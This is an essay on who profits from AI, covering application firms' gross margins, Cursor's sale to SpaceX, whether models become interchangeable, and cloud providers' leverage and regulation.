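A firm's reported gross margin depends heavily on how it classifies its costs. According to The Information, some start-ups count part of their spending on models as marketing, which improves the gross margin but leaves the overall loss unchanged. The search company Perplexity announced a gross margin of about 60 per cent for 2024. According to 凤凰网, Perplexity had classified about $33 million of computing and network costs, mostly for free and trial users, as research and development. Including those costs in the cost of sales would have made the margin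 negative.

Low margins may be temporary if firms are deliberately underpricing to win customers, and Bessemer's sample consists of the kind of company most likely to do that. LatePost also interviewed a founder whose product wrote university theses. In 2023 each thesis cost at most 0.2 yuan to generate and sold for about 70 yuan, and the firm's net profit margin was about 50 per cent. By 2025 students could get long essays from the chatbots of DeepSeek and Moonshot for less or for free, and the product's revenue eventually fell to zero. The firm's model costs had always been trivial, but it had no scarce asset once its customers could go straight to a model.

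### How Cursor's owners made their money

Cursor's early success brought Anthropic a great deal of business. In *"AI编程新贵"Cursor来时路* ("Cursor's road so far"), the journalist 鲍 cites an employee's account that Cursor provided 40 to 50 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the early days. Anthropic's executives privately told Cursor's managers that Claude Code was more a research project than a major commercial product. By February 2026, Claude Code was earning about $500 million a year more than Cursor.

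In January, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, told staff at an urgent meeting that the company had to develop its own models. It built one, Composer, on an open-weight model from Moonshot. Sacra reports that Cursor's gross margin had become slightly positive by April because of Composer and because the company sent more requests to cheaper models.

SpaceX, which also develops the Grok models, then bought Anysphere for $60 billion in shares, completing the deal on 14 August (Nordqvist, 2026, *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*). The price was 15 times Cursor's estimated annualised revenue in May, and the company had barely begun to earn a gross profit. SpaceX was probably attracted partly by Cursor's customers and data. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that recent versions of Grok had improved markedly after training on a large amount of Cursor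 data.

The sale fits Teece's theory, since Cursor had assets that a model developer could not quickly create. Its founders and investors received a large reward for finding and building a valuable use, though almost none of it came from annual profits. But the sale also moved the leading independent coding tool into a company that trains models. Application firms can therefore earn a lot from their discoveries while control of them becomes more centralised.

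### If models become interchangeable

People who are optimistic about application firms expect competing models to become so similar that developers can't charge much for them. The leading developer can charge more the further its model is ahead of the next best. Suppose an application firm earns $100 from a customer when it uses the best model, and $90 when it uses the second best, which it can buy for $20. The leading developer can charge at most $30, because above that price the firm would make more money with the rival's model. If the second-best model earned the firm only $40, the leader could charge up to $80. If the two models were equally good, the leader could charge no more than $20, and competition might push both prices down towards the cost of running the models.

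Some of the evidence supports this forecast. Open-weight models and falling prices give customers alternatives, and Cursor improved its margin partly by using them. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who have made no long-term commitment and can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. According to Kahn, the prospectus lists lower token prices as a risk, and the company has been offering discounts to businesses that sign multiyear contracts with a minimum spend.

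Cheap models help an application firm keep more profit only if its product is hard to replace. If twenty firms sell similar ordering tools to wholesalers, competition will lower prices and the wholesalers will get the savings. A firm with unusual data or loyal customers could keep more. So could a wholesaler that built its own tool, as long as competing wholesalers had nothing similar.

### If the developers stay ahead

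The opposite forecast is that leading developers will keep a valuable advantage and also deal directly with customers. Anthropic's accounts are the best evidence that models were not interchangeable in the first half of 2026. Its revenue was nearly seven times what it spent supplying tokens, although cheaper models were widely available. A general shortage of computing capacity may also have kept prices high. 钛媒体's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026) ("Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October") reports that annualised revenue rose by $10 billion in October alone, and that 11,900 customers were each paying more than $100,000 a year.

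Video generation is a similar case. According to 凤凰网, when Seedance 2.0 became clearly the best video model, its developer could charge 1 yuan per second and offer little discount even to large buyers. Application firms using the model typically had gross margins of about 30 per cent on paying customers.

Developers and other large technology companies also have an advantage in reaching users. Among 17 AI agents for office work in China, two-thirds of the new traffic between March and June went to products from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. Tencent's free version gave each user credits worth about 25 yuan a month. At a million users, that would cost about 25 million yuan a month, which few start-ups could afford. LatePost's interviews lean towards founders who struggled, but the traffic figures cover all 17 products and don't depend on the interviews.

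A lead can disappear quickly, though. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20 per cent below what the company had hoped for. Landymore attributes this largely to the disappointing reception of GPT-6.2. If that is right, customers do see differences between models, and a developer can't count on keeping them when a new model disappoints.

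Investors seem to expect the leading developers to keep substantial profits. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, more than 18 times its annualised revenue. Investors may be wrong, as the shareholders of railways and fibre networks were. The outcome could also differ by market. Developers may keep their advantage in difficult programming, where small improvements are worth a lot, while models for tasks such as reading plumbers' messages become cheap and interchangeable.

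### A centre in the cloud

Javaid Sofi argues in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that the companies that host AI models could also profit if models become cheap and interchangeable. Companies that follow Nadella's advice to treat models as replaceable will still need somewhere to run them, store their data and build their own tools, and Microsoft sells all of these services through Azure.

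Sofi compares this with an old strategy called commoditising the complement. When a product becomes cheaper, customers have more to spend on whatever they buy alongside it. In the 1980s Microsoft licensed its operating system, MS-DOS, to any computer maker. Computers became cheap and interchangeable, but customers still needed the operating system, and Microsoft kept the profits from it. In AI, the model would be the cheap, interchangeable product.

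The cloud market is already concentrated. According to Sofi, Amazon has about 28 per cent of it, Microsoft 21 per cent, Google 14 per cent and Oracle 4 per cent. Entry is expensive, as Microsoft's capital spending reached $37.5 billion in a single quarter by early 2026. Microsoft's Foundry service offers more than 11,000 models, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, but billing and deployment run through Azure whichever the customer chooses. Azure had revenue of more than $75 billion in the 2025 financial year, whereas one estimate puts Copilot's at $2 billion to $4 billion a year. Azure's figure reflects Microsoft's position in the cloud market rather than its income from AI, because it includes a great deal of ordinary computing.

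Leaving a cloud provider can be harder than changing models. A firm may have to rebuild the software that moves its data and retrain the people who run it. After a two-year investigation, Britain's competition regulator found that technical barriers, charges for moving data out and software licences all tie customers to their existing providers. A wholesaler could therefore choose among a hundred models and still depend on one cloud provider for all the infrastructure around them. That provider can be central to an ecosystem of independent application firms even if it owns neither the applications nor the best model.

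Model developers depend on the same companies. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. About half is due by the end of 2030, and many of the payments don't depend on how much AI its customers use. The main recipients include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, which now owns Cursor and also competes with Anthropic in developing models.

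The cloud companies' profits are not guaranteed, because they have to build the data centres first. If a large developer could not pay, the cloud companies would own chips that lose value within a few years. Competition among them could also lower prices if customers could easily switch providers.

### Would the public accept it?

Nadella also predicts in his essay that the public would not tolerate most of the value going to a few models. Governments have acted against powerful technology companies before. Microsoft faced an American antitrust case after it bundled its web browser with Windows, and a European investigation after it added its Teams software to Office. The European Union's Data Act now requires cloud companies to help customers leave, and from January 2027 it will ban charges for moving data out.

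These cases only weakly support the prediction. They concerned how companies treated competitors and customers, and none limited how much a company could earn. Microsoft is still large enough to invest tens of billions of dollars a year in AI.

People have also accepted very unequal returns. A World Intellectual Property Organization study, which Sofi cites against Nadella's comparison with outsourcing, found that Apple captured 42 per cent of the price of an iPhone 7 and Chinese labour about 1 per cent. Customers kept buying the phones, just as American shoppers kept using the largest retail chains as these took over much of the market. In both cases customers got something they wanted, often at a lower price, and many of the people who lost income lived elsewhere or had little political influence.

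AI could provoke more opposition if many voters lost their jobs to it, because cheaper software would be poor compensation for a lost salary. But opposition doesn't always produce a strong response. The British regulator's inquiry recommended that the regulator consider investigating whether Microsoft and Amazon need special rules. The regulator has so far relied on steps the two companies agreed to take on data charges and compatibility, and has opened a separate investigation into Microsoft's business software.
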